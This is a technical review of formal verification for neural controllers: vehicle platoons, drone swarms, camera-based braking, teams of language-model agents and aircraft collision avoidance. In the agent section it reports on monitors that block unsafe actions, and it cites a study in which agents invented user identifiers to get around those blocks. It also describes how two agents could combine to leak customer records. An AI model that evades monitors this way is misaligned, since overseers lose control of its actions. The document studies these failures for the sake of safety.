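Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, prove that certificates for five trucks can be reused for any longer platoon. Each truck measures its own speed and the gaps in front of and behind it. The middle three trucks share one certificate, while the first and last each have their own because each is next to a truck outside the controlled group.

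In a platoon of 100, the first two trucks have the same surroundings as trucks 1 and 2 of the short platoon, the last two match trucks 4 and 5, and the rest match truck 3. For the copying to work, each truck must have the same arrangement of neighbours as its counterpart, the same equations of motion and controller, and neighbours with the same certificates. Every inequality in the long platoon is then a copy of one in the short platoon. The zero-one abstraction for the guarding game also relies on identical agents, but it discards which agent did what, whereas these inequalities keep each neighbour's exact state.

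Zhang and colleagues trained networks on five trucks and four drones and ran them on 100 of each without retraining. They learned the certificates from samples and did not verify that the inequalities held, so the theorem's conclusion remains conditional on them.

The two later studies verify their certificates but state the structural condition differently, requiring a map that sends each agent of the new system to a different agent of the verified one. Three hundred vehicles cannot map to three in this way, so the theorem as written covers only moves to a system of the same size or smaller. Matching each vehicle's surroundings separately, as with the trucks, avoids this problem.

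Copying is enough for the 2025 certificates because the limit on the weights applies to each agent separately. The same is true of the 2026 barrier functions, which provide the safety guarantee. But the 2026 stability guarantee also requires the whole table of weights to describe a stable system, and a longer platoon can fail this test even if every row is a copy.

Suppose each vehicle's score falls at a rate equal to the score itself, while each adjacent vehicle raises it at 0.6 times that neighbour's score. The condition holds for three or four vehicles but fails for five or more. A vehicle with two neighbours can receive a total push of 1.2, which exceeds its own rate of decline. In a short platoon, the end vehicles have only one neighbour each, which is just enough to compensate. If vehicles respond only to the one ahead, the condition holds at any length, but disturbances can still grow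 down the line.

### What Marabou checked for the drones

*Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents VSMANC, a method for steering drones to assigned positions without collisions. VSMANC trains a controller together with a decentralised barrier function, which each drone evaluates from its own position and its view of what is nearby. All drones share the same two networks. Each drone's view is a small grid in which 1 marks a cell containing a drone or obstacle and 0 marks an empty cell, so the input stays the same size regardless of the number of drones.

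The researchers compared VSMANC with other methods on 8 to 64 drones. In another test, they trained it on 8 drones and ran it on groups of 4 to 1,024. With 32 drones, its safety rate was 0.99, meaning that drones spent an average of 99% of the time outside the danger zone around other drones and obstacles. These results come from simulations, and the accompanying proof covers much less.

Marabou could not handle the original barrier network, so the researchers trained a smaller network to imitate it. The best version had two layers, with 64 and 32 neurons. Marabou checked that its output was at least zero for permitted starts and safe positions, and negative for dangerous ones. It did not check the condition on how the output changes as the drones move, and the method treats the equations of motion as unknown.

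Without that condition, there is no proof that the drones avoid collisions. A function equal to the distance to the nearest drone minus the required separation would also have the right signs, even if the controller flew every drone straight at its neighbour.

The smaller network is also a poor copy. When tested on 100 random states, the two networks agreed on which states violate the safety conditions with an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this step loses some rigour.

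Verification still helped with training. After five rounds of retraining on Marabou's counterexamples, the safety rate reached 0.998 in the best setting, against 0.968 with counterexamples from random sampling. Ten drones also completed 20 simulated outdoor flights without a collision, though the true collision rate could still be as high as about 14% per flight, at 95% confidence.

Other barrier functions use the states of neighbours rather than an occupancy grid. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses one that takes a fixed number of agents as input but must satisfy its inequality in every larger group. The paper leaves obstacles out of its scalability tests because obstacles are known to cause deadlocks with this controller. In their survey, Garg and colleagues rate learned certificates as offering safety guarantees in theory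 but not in practice.

### The price of reuse

Copying a certificate requires knowing which agents influence which. A platoon suits this because each vehicle has at most two neighbours. In a star-shaped network, one check can cover all the outer agents, but the hub's inequality involves all of them and grows with the network.

Neighbours can also change, for instance when a car cuts in. The 2026 certificates allow for this, but the safety proof assumes that each barrier score changes smoothly over time. When a new vehicle comes within range, the input to the barrier function jumps, so the score could jump from positive to negative without violating the inequality that Marabou checked.

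Agents do not have to be identical. If the equations of motion depend linearly on some unknown parameters and the certificate is a convex function, checking the extreme combinations of parameter values is enough. Two parameters that each lie in a range have four such combinations, but ten have 1,024, so reusing a certificate saves less computation when vehicles differ in many parameters.

The limit on how strongly agents influence one another restricts the choice of controller, since one that overreacts to its neighbours may have no valid certificate. *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ₂ Stability Guarantees* (2026) instead builds a limit into the network. A conventional controller provides the main command, and a recurrent network adds a correction. The network's design caps how much it can amplify a signal. If this cap multiplied by the amplification of the rest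 of the vehicle is below 1, the loop between them is stable. For example, if the rest of the vehicle amplifies signals by a factor of 2, the network's cap must be below 0.5. This avoids searching the trained network for counterexamples, but it rules out networks that might perform better.

The controllers in the platoon studies also receive information that a real vehicle would have to estimate. In the 2026 simulations, the vehicles send one another their exact positions and speeds, and the researchers leave delays, disturbances and tests on real robots to future work. The neural networks output accelerations and do not interpret camera images.

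The 2025 inequality could in principle include perception errors in the disturbance d. In the example with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, a constant disturbance of 1 can raise the scores by up to 10, so even small errors would matter. The proof would also need a guaranteed limit on the perception network's error in every situation the vehicle might meet.

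## Agents that see through cameras

A robot with a camera receives an image rather than exact positions and speeds, and a neural network has to estimate from it where everything is. Even a 32 × 32 pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, whereas a VerticalCAS network has four inputs.

A verifier also needs to know which pictures the camera can produce in each state of the world. The equations of motion determine where a car will be a moment later, but no comparable formula gives the colour of each pixel when the car is 20 metres from an obstacle at dusk.

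Much of the work on image networks avoids this difficulty by starting from one photograph and letting every pixel vary slightly. This models sensor noise reasonably well but movement poorly. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a small change in camera angle can change every pixel. Pixel limits wide enough to cover that change would admit countless images that no camera could take, and would be too loose to prove anything.

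### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best current evidence comes from an annual competition in which teams submit verifiers and the organisers run them on the same networks under fixed time limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool solves a query if it proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. The table shows how many queries the most successful tool solved on four of the benchmarks.

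| Benchmark | Network parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Indoor robot camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |

The networks in the last row are the largest, but they have only five inputs because part of each network generates the image. The robot-camera queries allow very little movement, for example a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. Each photograph query had a time limit of 100 seconds. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the photograph queries and had removed the easiest ones.

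The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 numbers as input, but some of its 18 queries change only a single pixel. The best tools can still fail on much smaller networks. On one image classifier trained to resist small changes to its input, α,β-CROWN left 14% of 10,000 test images undecided after spending 1,000 seconds on each.

Memory is another limit, because the leading tools run on graphics processors (GPUs) and keep most of their working data in GPU memory. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tested two ways of splitting the computation across two GPUs. The first divides both the network's weights and the matrices used to compute bounds. It cut peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB for a very wide network, but on a six-layer network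 it loosened some bounds by more than 700, which made them useless. The second divides only the weights, which leaves the bounds unchanged and reduces peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks.

Neither figure applies to a full proof with branch and bound. For every undecided ReLU, the verifier adjusts the slope of a bounding line, and it stores separate slopes for each branch it is working on. In one test on a network for handwritten digits, the weights took up 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB, so dividing the weights saved almost no memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore consider dividing the slopes the critical next step.

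All these queries are open-loop. The networks in closed-loop proofs are much smaller.

### A trained stand-in for the camera

The main test in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* is a car that must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the distance d, up to 60 metres, and the speed v, up to 30 m/s. Since no formula describes the camera, the researchers train a surrogate, a neural network that draws the picture for a given state. One step of the loop, a twentieth of a second, then works as follows:

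1. The surrogate draws a 32 × 32 image from the state and the height of the sun.
2. A perception network estimates the distance from the image.
3. A controller turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1.
4. The state changes to d′ = d − 0.05v and v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

The sun's height is a latent variable, an input that represents a condition the state leaves out. It ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The surrogate first turns the state into a coarse 4 × 4 map and doubles its resolution three times. The sun's height then rescales and shifts each colour channel, so the state controls the shapes in the picture and the sun's height controls their appearance.

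Earlier surrogates were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce varied images from random numbers. Those numbers have no physical meaning, so a proof that covers a range of them does not correspond to any range of weather or lighting. GANs can also be large. The one for the colour version of this task has 3.86 million parameters, compared with 28,591 for the new surrogate. On a measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the new surrogate scored 0.82 on simulated images it had not been trained on, and the GAN scored 0.49.

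The verifier bounds every pixel over a range of starting states and all heights of the sun. It uses the pixel bounds to bound the estimated distance, then the braking command, then the next state. The bounds allow the sun to jump to a different height at every step, so the verifier can raise false alarms, but it cannot miss a crash that is possible in the surrogate system.

### Ten thousand starting cells

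The researchers divide the starting states into a 100 × 100 grid, with cells 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. For each cell, they first simulate 5,000 random runs. If any end in a crash, they mark the whole cell unsafe. Otherwise, the verifier computes forward reachable sets for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. If the sets are too loose, it splits the cell into 4, 16 or 36 smaller ones and tries again. For cells that are still undecided, it works backwards from the collision to show that the states reached so far cannot lead to it.

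| Surrogate | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues, 2025 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new method determines whether each greyscale cell is safe. It does the same for 82% of the colour cells, but proves only 47% of the colour cells safe. The perception network does not cause most of the crashes, because in nearly a third of the starting region no controller could stop the car in time. By the equation for speed, full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 metres to stop.

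Working backwards settled most of the safe cells, including 4,216 of the 4,677 in colour. The researchers have analysed only three of the colour cells that remain undecided. They estimate that finishing the analysis would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours, or 150 days on a single GPU.

The choice of perception network matters as much as the choice of surrogate. The colour results use a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters, which misjudges the distance by 0.38 metres on average. In about ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with this network, but only 10 with a 1.73-million-parameter network that uses attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence one another. The larger network's average error is less than half as large, at 0.17 metres, but each proof took about twelve times as many GPU-hours.

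These proofs are about the surrogate system. The researchers measured how closely its pictures resemble those from a driving simulator, but they have no formal guarantee connecting the surrogate to a simulated or real camera. They also do not claim that their bounds hold despite rounding errors in the computation.

### Surrogates without latent variables

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, leave out latent variables, so each state produces exactly one image. They train the surrogate to be most accurate in the parts of the image where accuracy affects the controller. They find those parts by covering one small patch at a time and measuring how much the controller's action changes.

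The verifier can compute tighter bounds because it has no latent variables to account for. On a braking task and three standard control exercises, its bounds on how far the system was from violating its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Geng and colleagues also split undecided cells along whichever state variable most affects the controller's actions. For a cart balancing a pole, this left 8% of the starting set undecided, compared with 22% when they halved every variable for the same computing time.

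The surrogate cannot represent changes in light. It produces one picture per state, so a proof that uses it does not cover the same road at dusk. The stochastic model includes this variation through the sun's height.

### Bounding the error instead of the network

A perception contract avoids modelling the picture. It specifies, for each true state, a set of outputs that the perception system may produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

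- **Conformance:** in every state and environment covered, the network's output is in the allowed set.
- **Correctness:** if the output is always in the allowed set, the system stays safe.

Suppose a car has to start braking at least 20 metres from an obstacle, and the contract allows the estimated distance to be wrong by up to 1 metre. A controller that brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 21 metres is then correct, because at a true distance of 20 metres the estimate can't be higher than 21. This argument doesn't involve pixels or neurons, so it is equally easy for a network of any size.

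Conformance is the hard part to prove because the error must never exceed 1 metre in any picture the camera might take. Researchers generally only test this on data. In earlier work on lane keeping that Miao and colleagues describe, program analysis proved correctness by assuming conformance, which recorded inputs and outputs supported but did not prove.

The assumption sometimes fails in practice. Miao and colleagues used a related method to correct perception errors while a simulated car was driving. The method learns from data which true states could produce a given perception output, and the car then acts as if the most dangerous of them were real. In 33 of 45 cruise-control scenarios where the original system had violated safety, the correction prevented the violation. The researchers suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the learned set of possible states did not always include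 the true one.

A new environment makes such failures more likely. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, estimate this risk separately. They first build a model of the perception errors from data, with a range for each error probability, and compute the lowest chance of safe operation within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the ranges still hold. For example, they might estimate statistically that the model has a 95% probability of fitting the new environment, and prove that, if it does, a run has at least a 99% chance of being safe.

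### A drone formation that navigates by camera

*Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (Hsieh, Koh and colleagues, 2022) applies a perception contract to several drones that fly in a chain behind a leader, each with a camera pointed at the ground. Each drone calculates its position relative to the drone ahead by finding at least eight points that appear in both drones' pictures. The software uses conventional image matching, not a neural network, but the contract would have the same form for either.

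The contract rounds distances to powers of a number a, and requires the true and estimated distances to round to the same value. If a is 1.21, the estimate for a drone about 10 metres away must be between roughly 9 and 11 metres, and the estimate for one 2 metres away must be between about 1.8 and 2.2 metres. The permitted error grows with distance, as the measured errors do. Directions are also rounded, but in equal steps.

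The controller uses only the rounded values, so a perception error that satisfies the contract doesn't affect the controller. Hsieh and colleagues prove that the formation then behaves like a known algorithm for averaging whole numbers. Drones that start from suitable positions reach the desired formation, and each stays within a safe range of distances from the one ahead. The proof holds for any number of drones, and the same contract applies to every link in the chain.

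Adding drones lengthens the manoeuvre. For N followers, the upper limit on the expected number of updates is proportional to N(N² − 1)(N − 1), which is 120 times as large for ten drones as for four. The safety condition covers only neighbours in the chain, so it does not rule out a collision between, say, the first and third drones.

The researchers fitted the contract to 10,000 simulated pairs of pictures, taken with two drones between 2 and 20 metres apart. A contract that covered every sample could be too loose for the safety proof, so they also fitted versions that ignore the worst 1% or 10% of errors. Each update uses two estimates, so if each estimate had an independent 1% chance of violating the contract, the chance of getting through 35 updates without a violation would be slightly under a half. Once a violation occurs, the proof no longer applies, even if the drones don't collide.

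Fog makes the contract looser. The value of *a* needed to cover 99% of the errors rises faster than exponentially with fog density, and in thick fog it is too large for the safety proof to apply from any starting position. The measurements cover different fog densities, scenery and distances between two drones, but not different numbers of drones.

### What several cameras might cost

None of these vision studies or the multi-agent studies described earlier varies the number of agents with an image-processing network in the loop. A rough calculation from the braking results shows why such an experiment would be difficult.

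Suppose several cars approach the same crossing on different roads, and each has a camera that shows all the others. Every car adds two state variables, its speed and its distance from the crossing. With 100 cells per variable, each added car multiplies the number of starting cells by 10,000. Each cell also needs a surrogate, a perception network and a controller for every car. The greyscale braking proof took an average of 0.104 GPU-hours per cell. If that were the cost per car in each cell, the totals would be:

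| Cars | State variables | Starting cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with a stationary obstacle | 2 | 10⁴ | 1,043 |
| 2 | 4 | 10⁸ | 21 million |
| 3 | 6 | 10¹² | 310 billion |

Ten thousand GPUs could finish the two-car case in about three months, but the three-car case would take them more than 3,000 years. A coarser grid would need fewer cells, but the bounds in each would be looser. The estimate also leaves out how uncertainty about one car's position spreads to the other cars through their cameras.

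The size of the network's input stays the same as agents are added, because a picture has the same number of pixels whether it shows one car or five, but the number of pixels whose value is uncertain grows. Estornell and colleagues calculate bounds on pixel values for simple scenes without a trained surrogate. They move a separate cut-out of each object as the state changes, bound the effect on each pixel, and layer the cut-outs over the background. A pixel shows the background only if no object covers it, so its bounds depend on every object that might be there. The layers have a fixed order from back to front, so if either of two cars could pass in front of the other, the calculation would presumably have to treat each order as a separate case.

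Checking the cars in pairs, as ReBAR does, would reduce the total for three cars from 310 billion to about 63 million GPU-hours if the third car could be ignored. But the third car also appears in the pictures, so its position would be another latent variable, and in some positions it would hide one car of the pair from the other. No perception network can reliably locate a car that is out of sight, so the proof would fail for those positions unless the driving rules allowed for hidden cars. A perception contract would face the same problem, since its error limit would have to hold even when the view is blocked. The drone formation avoids this problem because the cameras point at the ground and the drones do not need to see one another.

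## Teams of language-model agents

The perception networks in closed-loop proofs are tiny compared with language models, which have billions of parameters. Researchers who verify teams of language-model agents therefore leave the model's neurons out of the proof and verify the software around it.

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action, such as searching a database, sending an email or handing a task to another agent. Developers call these actions tools. Ordinary code, called the harness, runs the chosen tool and adds the result to the model's next input. A verifier can describe the harness as a state machine.

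### Proofs that allow any output

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", a component that may return anything at any time. Suppose a purchasing agent can read an invoice, ask a manager for approval or pay, and must never pay without approval. If the harness offers the payment tool only after approval, the rule holds whatever the model outputs. If the harness always offers it, the verifier finds a run in which the agent pays without approval, even though a well-trained model might never do that. The engineer can then add a filter that blocks unapproved payments and verify the filtered system.

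Assuming that each language model can take any action in any situation removes the ReLU switches that arise from encoding a network neuron by neuron, but keeps the joint actions. The proof takes no longer for a large model than for a small one, and it still holds if the developer replaces the model. However, the proof uses nothing the model has learned. For two aircraft with VerticalCAS, the same approach would let the networks issue any advisory in any situation, and hardly any proof of separation would succeed.

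Many of the rules concern what an agent may do. Fang's library of 23 templates includes rules that an agent may call only approved tools and may never send an email after deleting a file. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* defines 16 properties for the agent that distributes the work and 14 for the life cycle of each task.

Other proofs concern the plan. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a graph from the developer's code, with a node for each model call, tool call or human approval and an edge for each possible next step. To check that a human approves every sensitive action, the tool removes the approval nodes and looks for any remaining path to a sensitive tool, since such a path would bypass the human. The time this check takes is proportional to the size of the graph.

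Proofs about protocols cover the order and form of messages. *μACP* (2026) defines a protocol with four message types and checks a model of it that omits the messages' contents. The accompanying machine-checked proofs take about 20 seconds in total.

### How composing agents changes the complexity class

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour. They argue that adding agents changes the complexity class of verification, not just the size of the problem.

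This analysis assumes that each agent is a finite state machine with known transitions, that the agents run concurrently, and that the requirement is a formula in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. For one agent and a fixed formula, checking takes time polynomial in the number of states. For several agents, the verifier must consider their joint states. Ten agents with ten states each have up to ten billion joint states, although their separate descriptions list only 100 states.

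Checking whether a team ever reaches a bad state is PSPACE-complete, a result that Dantas and colleagues take from a 2000 paper by Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper. The problem is in PSPACE because a search does not have to store all the joint states at once, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the descriptions. It is also as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because small state machines can act as the memory cells of a computer. Checking the team can then amount to checking whether a program with polynomial memory ever reaches a certain line.

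The change of complexity class depends on how the input is measured. The check is still polynomial in the number of joint states, so the result reflects only the familiar multiplication of those states. It also assumes that a single agent's states are listed one by one. If a short program or a neural network describes the agent instead, even one agent can make the problem PSPACE-hard, as it is for neural-symbolic agents.

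Dantas and colleagues also consider whether a group of agents can ensure an outcome whatever the others do, the kind of question VenMAS was used to answer for two aircraft. The question is undecidable if agents cannot see one another's states but remember everything they have observed. The researchers call hidden states the realistic case, since language-model agents do not see one another's internal reasoning. But real agents have limited memory, and the survey defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions. With a fixed number of steps and finitely many states, there are only finitely many strategies to check, so the problem is decidable.

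Tools can make even a single agent's safety undecidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is safe only if the first program never halts, and whether a program halts is undecidable. If the agent's context, values and running time are bounded, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete. This bounded result extends to any fixed number of agents, but the problem becomes undecidable again if the number is unlimited.

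### Which costs researchers have measured

The table below shows how the computation needed for verification grows with plan length and the number of agents. It puts the formulas from the survey's table into words. AgentSpec checks rules while an agent runs, and ProbGuard predicts violations from a probabilistic model learned from earlier runs.

| Method | Growth with plan length | Growth with number of agents | Reported limit |
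|---|---|---|---|
| Rule monitor (AgentSpec) | Constant per action | Not tested beyond one | Milliseconds per rule |
| Temporal-logic check, one agent | Linear in model size, exponential in formula length | Not applicable | 5 to 30 actions |
| Temporal-logic check, several agents | Polynomial in model size | PSPACE-complete | Not tested |
| Strategies, full information | Polynomial in model and formula size | Polynomial | Not tested |
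| Strategies, hidden states | Undecidable | Undecidable | Not applicable |
| Workflow graph (Agentproof) | Graph size times policy size | Single-agent workflows only | 5,000 nodes in under a second |
| Probabilistic model (ProbGuard) | Polynomial in number of states | Not tested beyond one | Two application areas |

The only measured times are the milliseconds per rule and the sub-second graph checks. The 5 to 30 actions are the range of plan lengths that existing systems handle, and the two application areas are only the ones where ProbGuard was tested. The growth formulas come from theory. The column for the number of agents contains no measurements, and most entries for plan length give the required computation in terms of model size instead.

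Verifying strategies with full information takes time polynomial in the size of the joint model. This model lists every joint action, so the time can still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Agentproof also accepts teams built with the AutoGen and CrewAI frameworks, so its entry is too narrow. For AutoGen, it draws a graph of which agent may speak after which, and for CrewAI it creates one node per task. Adding an agent therefore adds nodes instead of multiplying the states, which helps explain why the checks are fast. The tradeoff is that the tool defines a run as a single path through the graph, so it cannot detect a conflict between two branches that run at the same time.

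### Two to four robots with one planner

Dantas and colleagues identify two multi-agent verification studies among the 38 in their survey. One of them, *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5 to plan assembly work for two to four robots. It includes measurements for different numbers of agents, which the survey's table omits.

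The language model turns a product description into tasks and sets which tasks must come before others. The verifier builds a joint state machine for the robots and searches every order in which the plan allows tasks to start and finish. Some safety rules fix an order, such as moving a pin before a gear, and others forbid two events from happening at once. If the plan can break a rule, the verifier returns an example of the violation to the model, which has up to five attempts to repair the plan. The table shows averages over 20 trials, except for the counts of robots, parts, rules and states.

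| Robots | Parts | Rules | States explored | Verification time | Rules satisfied, model alone | Rules satisfied, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 170 | 0.10 s | 50% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1,378 | 1.53 s | 76% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 14,618 | 25.46 s | 50% | 86.3% |

Each larger scenario takes about 16 times as long to verify as the one before. In the guarding game, an extra agent multiplied the time by about 3 or 4 over two or three steps. But these scenarios also add parts and rules, and the verifier repeats its search for every rule, so the extra robots account for only some of the growth. If the trend continued, the next scenario would take about seven minutes and the one after that about two hours.

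The robots are not language models, and the same planner plans for all of them, so the experiment measures the effort of coordinating more robots, not more language models. Rule satisfaction stays below 100% because GPT-5 sometimes fails to repair a plan even after the verifier has found the problem.

### One agent in AgentVerify

Fang's AgentVerify experiment has one agent, and its rules are in linear temporal logic, although Dantas and colleagues include AgentVerify as the other multi-agent study in their survey and describe it as using a branching-time logic. The agent uses GPT-4-turbo with 15 tools, and the state machine has about 120 states.

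The most accurate version checks each recorded run after it ends, which takes 142 milliseconds for runs of 8 to 42 steps. It can show whether that run broke a rule, but not whether the agent could break the rule in another run. It was 87% accurate across 15 scenarios, compared with 80% for simple checks before and after each action, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Another version is more relevant to teams because it splits the system into parts. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning to check the agent's memory, tools, external connections and human interface separately, each under assumptions about the others. In theory, if every part passes, the whole system is safe. But this version missed 73% of the violations in the experiment, so its assumptions or its implementation must have been inadequate. Fang specified the parts by hand.

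Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, modelled two agents that share a memory. One agent reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds preparing a booking. Meanwhile the date changes to 21 June, and the agent books the old date. A model checker found examples of four such failures with two agents, at most two memory cells and at most four operations. Khan then used a proof tool to verify software that detects or prevents them. The proofs assume that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. At run time, locking the shared data to prevent failures used up to 2.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

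### Combining proofs about separate agents

Dantas and colleagues found no general method for combining proofs about separate agents into a proof about a team of arbitrary structure. Combining them is difficult because a team can do things that none of its members can do alone. Suppose one agent may read customer records but not send emails, while another may send emails but not read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if the first copies a record into a message and the second emails it. Franco and Gershenson prove more generally that agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together.

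A contract between the two agents could close this gap. The first would guarantee that its messages never contain customer data, and the proof about the second would rely on that guarantee. But if the first agent's model may output anything, the guarantee has to come from a filter. A filter can easily block a message of the wrong type, but recognising a paraphrased customer record is much harder.

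Protocol-based methods avoid part of the problem by starting with a description of the whole team. Suppose a planner sends a task to a programmer, who sends code to a reviewer, who replies to the planner. Software can derive each agent's part from this description. For example, the programmer must wait for a task and then send code. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) uses this approach to prove that agents do not deadlock, even when the workflow is generated at run time. *Concordat* (2026) takes a related approach, using a type to specify the permitted sequence of messages.

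These methods can handle many team structures, but they do not prove that the contents of a message are true or harmless. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) takes a more practical approach and checks each message as it arrives, but it does not prove anything that holds for every possible conversation. None of this work provides the general framework that Dantas and colleagues found missing.

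Teams without a suitable protocol can deadlock. In *DPBench* (2026), five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents sharing resources deadlocked in 90% of trials. Three rounds of discussion before each action reduced this to almost zero. However, the agents then did what they had announced only 76% of the time, so a proof about the discussion alone would not cover their actions.

### Wrong rules and false messages

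A formal proof can be correct and still verify the wrong requirement if it starts from a mistranslated rule. Lim and colleagues use a language model to translate safety rules into logic and assume that an expert has confirmed the result. Without that check, the verifier could enforce a misread instruction. On a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, 96% of GPT-4o's translations of planning problems were valid in form, but only 25% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34%. Newer models may do better.

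Another gap is that an agent can follow a protocol perfectly while reporting that a failed payment succeeded, and every later agent may act on that false claim. A digital signature shows only who sent the message. *PCM* (2026) proposes that agents attach evidence recorded by a service they cannot control. Such evidence can show that a tool call took place, but not that it was the right call.

Blocking forbidden actions does not ensure that the agents complete their work safely. Dantas and colleagues review a study of customer-service tasks in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often invented user identifiers to get around the blocks. The study used two fairly small models, so the percentages may not apply to stronger ones.

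A team can also change after the proof, because some frameworks let agents add new members or change who may call whom while they work. Xavier and colleagues note that their guarantees may then no longer hold unless the tool checks the new graph.

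## What aviation regulators accept as evidence for encounters with several aircraft

Regulators approved collision-avoidance systems for aircraft long before anyone could verify a neural network, and the evidence for these systems comes mostly from simulation. For ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones, this evidence can be compared with formal proof, because researchers have also verified neural networks that could replace the system's largest component.

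### A lookup table and its compressed copy

Like ACAS Xu, the other ACAS X systems choose their advisories from tables computed in advance. The designers assign penalties to near-collisions and unnecessary alerts, and model how likely each advisory is to lead from one state to another. A program then calculates the expected penalty of every advisory in every state. In flight, the system looks up the current state each second and picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. In a Flight Safety Foundation example, not alerting the pilot has a penalty of 0.8 and levelling off has a penalty of 0.1, so the system advises levelling off.

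In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues studied the table for turns from an early sXu prototype. The table has 121 million states and five advisories and takes up about 2 GB, like the ACAS Xu table. Earlier work had shown that a neural network could reduce the memory by a factor of about 1,000. Irfan and colleagues trained 50 networks with 150 ReLU neurons each, which together take up 792 kB, a reduction by a factor of about 2,600. The networks give the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of states.

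The researchers first checked the networks alone. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes and used Marabou to test whether a network gives that advisory everywhere in the box. They sampled about 1% of the boxes, 36,375 in all. The median box took 3 seconds, but the three hardest took up to 45 minutes on 96 threads. On average, the networks gave the expected advisory in 97.7% of the volume tested, though the figure for the worst network was 67%.

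A wrong advisory may not cause a collision, because the system can correct it a second later. The researchers also verified the closed loop, with one intruder. They divided the intruder's relative position and heading into cells, found which advisories the networks could give in each cell, and followed the aircraft from there. With 6.9 million cells, the analysis took about three hours per network and was inconclusive. With 34.6 million cells, it took about four hours per network and proved that when the aircraft lose vertical separation, the intruder is always at least 1,000 ft away horizontally, which is beyond the 500 ft limit for a near-collision.

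The proof assumes that the drone flies at 186 ft/s and turns at exactly the advised rate, while the intruder flies straight at 142 ft/s. When Irfan and colleagues let both turn rates vary by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed distance fell to 819 ft. At 0.2 degrees per second it fell to 475 ft, so the proof failed, possibly because the analysis over-approximates. For the original table, the same analysis guaranteed only 781 ft with exact turns and 410 ft with a variation of 0.1 degrees per second.

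Checking fifty networks at four hours each takes about 200 machine-hours for one pair of speeds. The table contains 72 pairs, so checking them all would take about 14,400 machine-hours and would still leave out the speeds in between.

The table version had already flown by then, in test flights at an airport in New York State that *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2018) describes as the first. Irfan and colleagues mention plans to fly the network version too. The standards body RTCA has since issued DO-396, a standard for ACAS sXu. *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) still describes the ACAS X logic as a lookup table. Research on the compressed form continues, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) uses a collision-avoidance system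 with neural compression to test a method for specifying the conditions in which a learned component may operate.

### Several intruders at once

A second intruder would add at least its distance, direction and heading to the table. These three variables have 33,620 combinations at the prototype's resolution, so a 2 GB table would grow to more than 60 TB.

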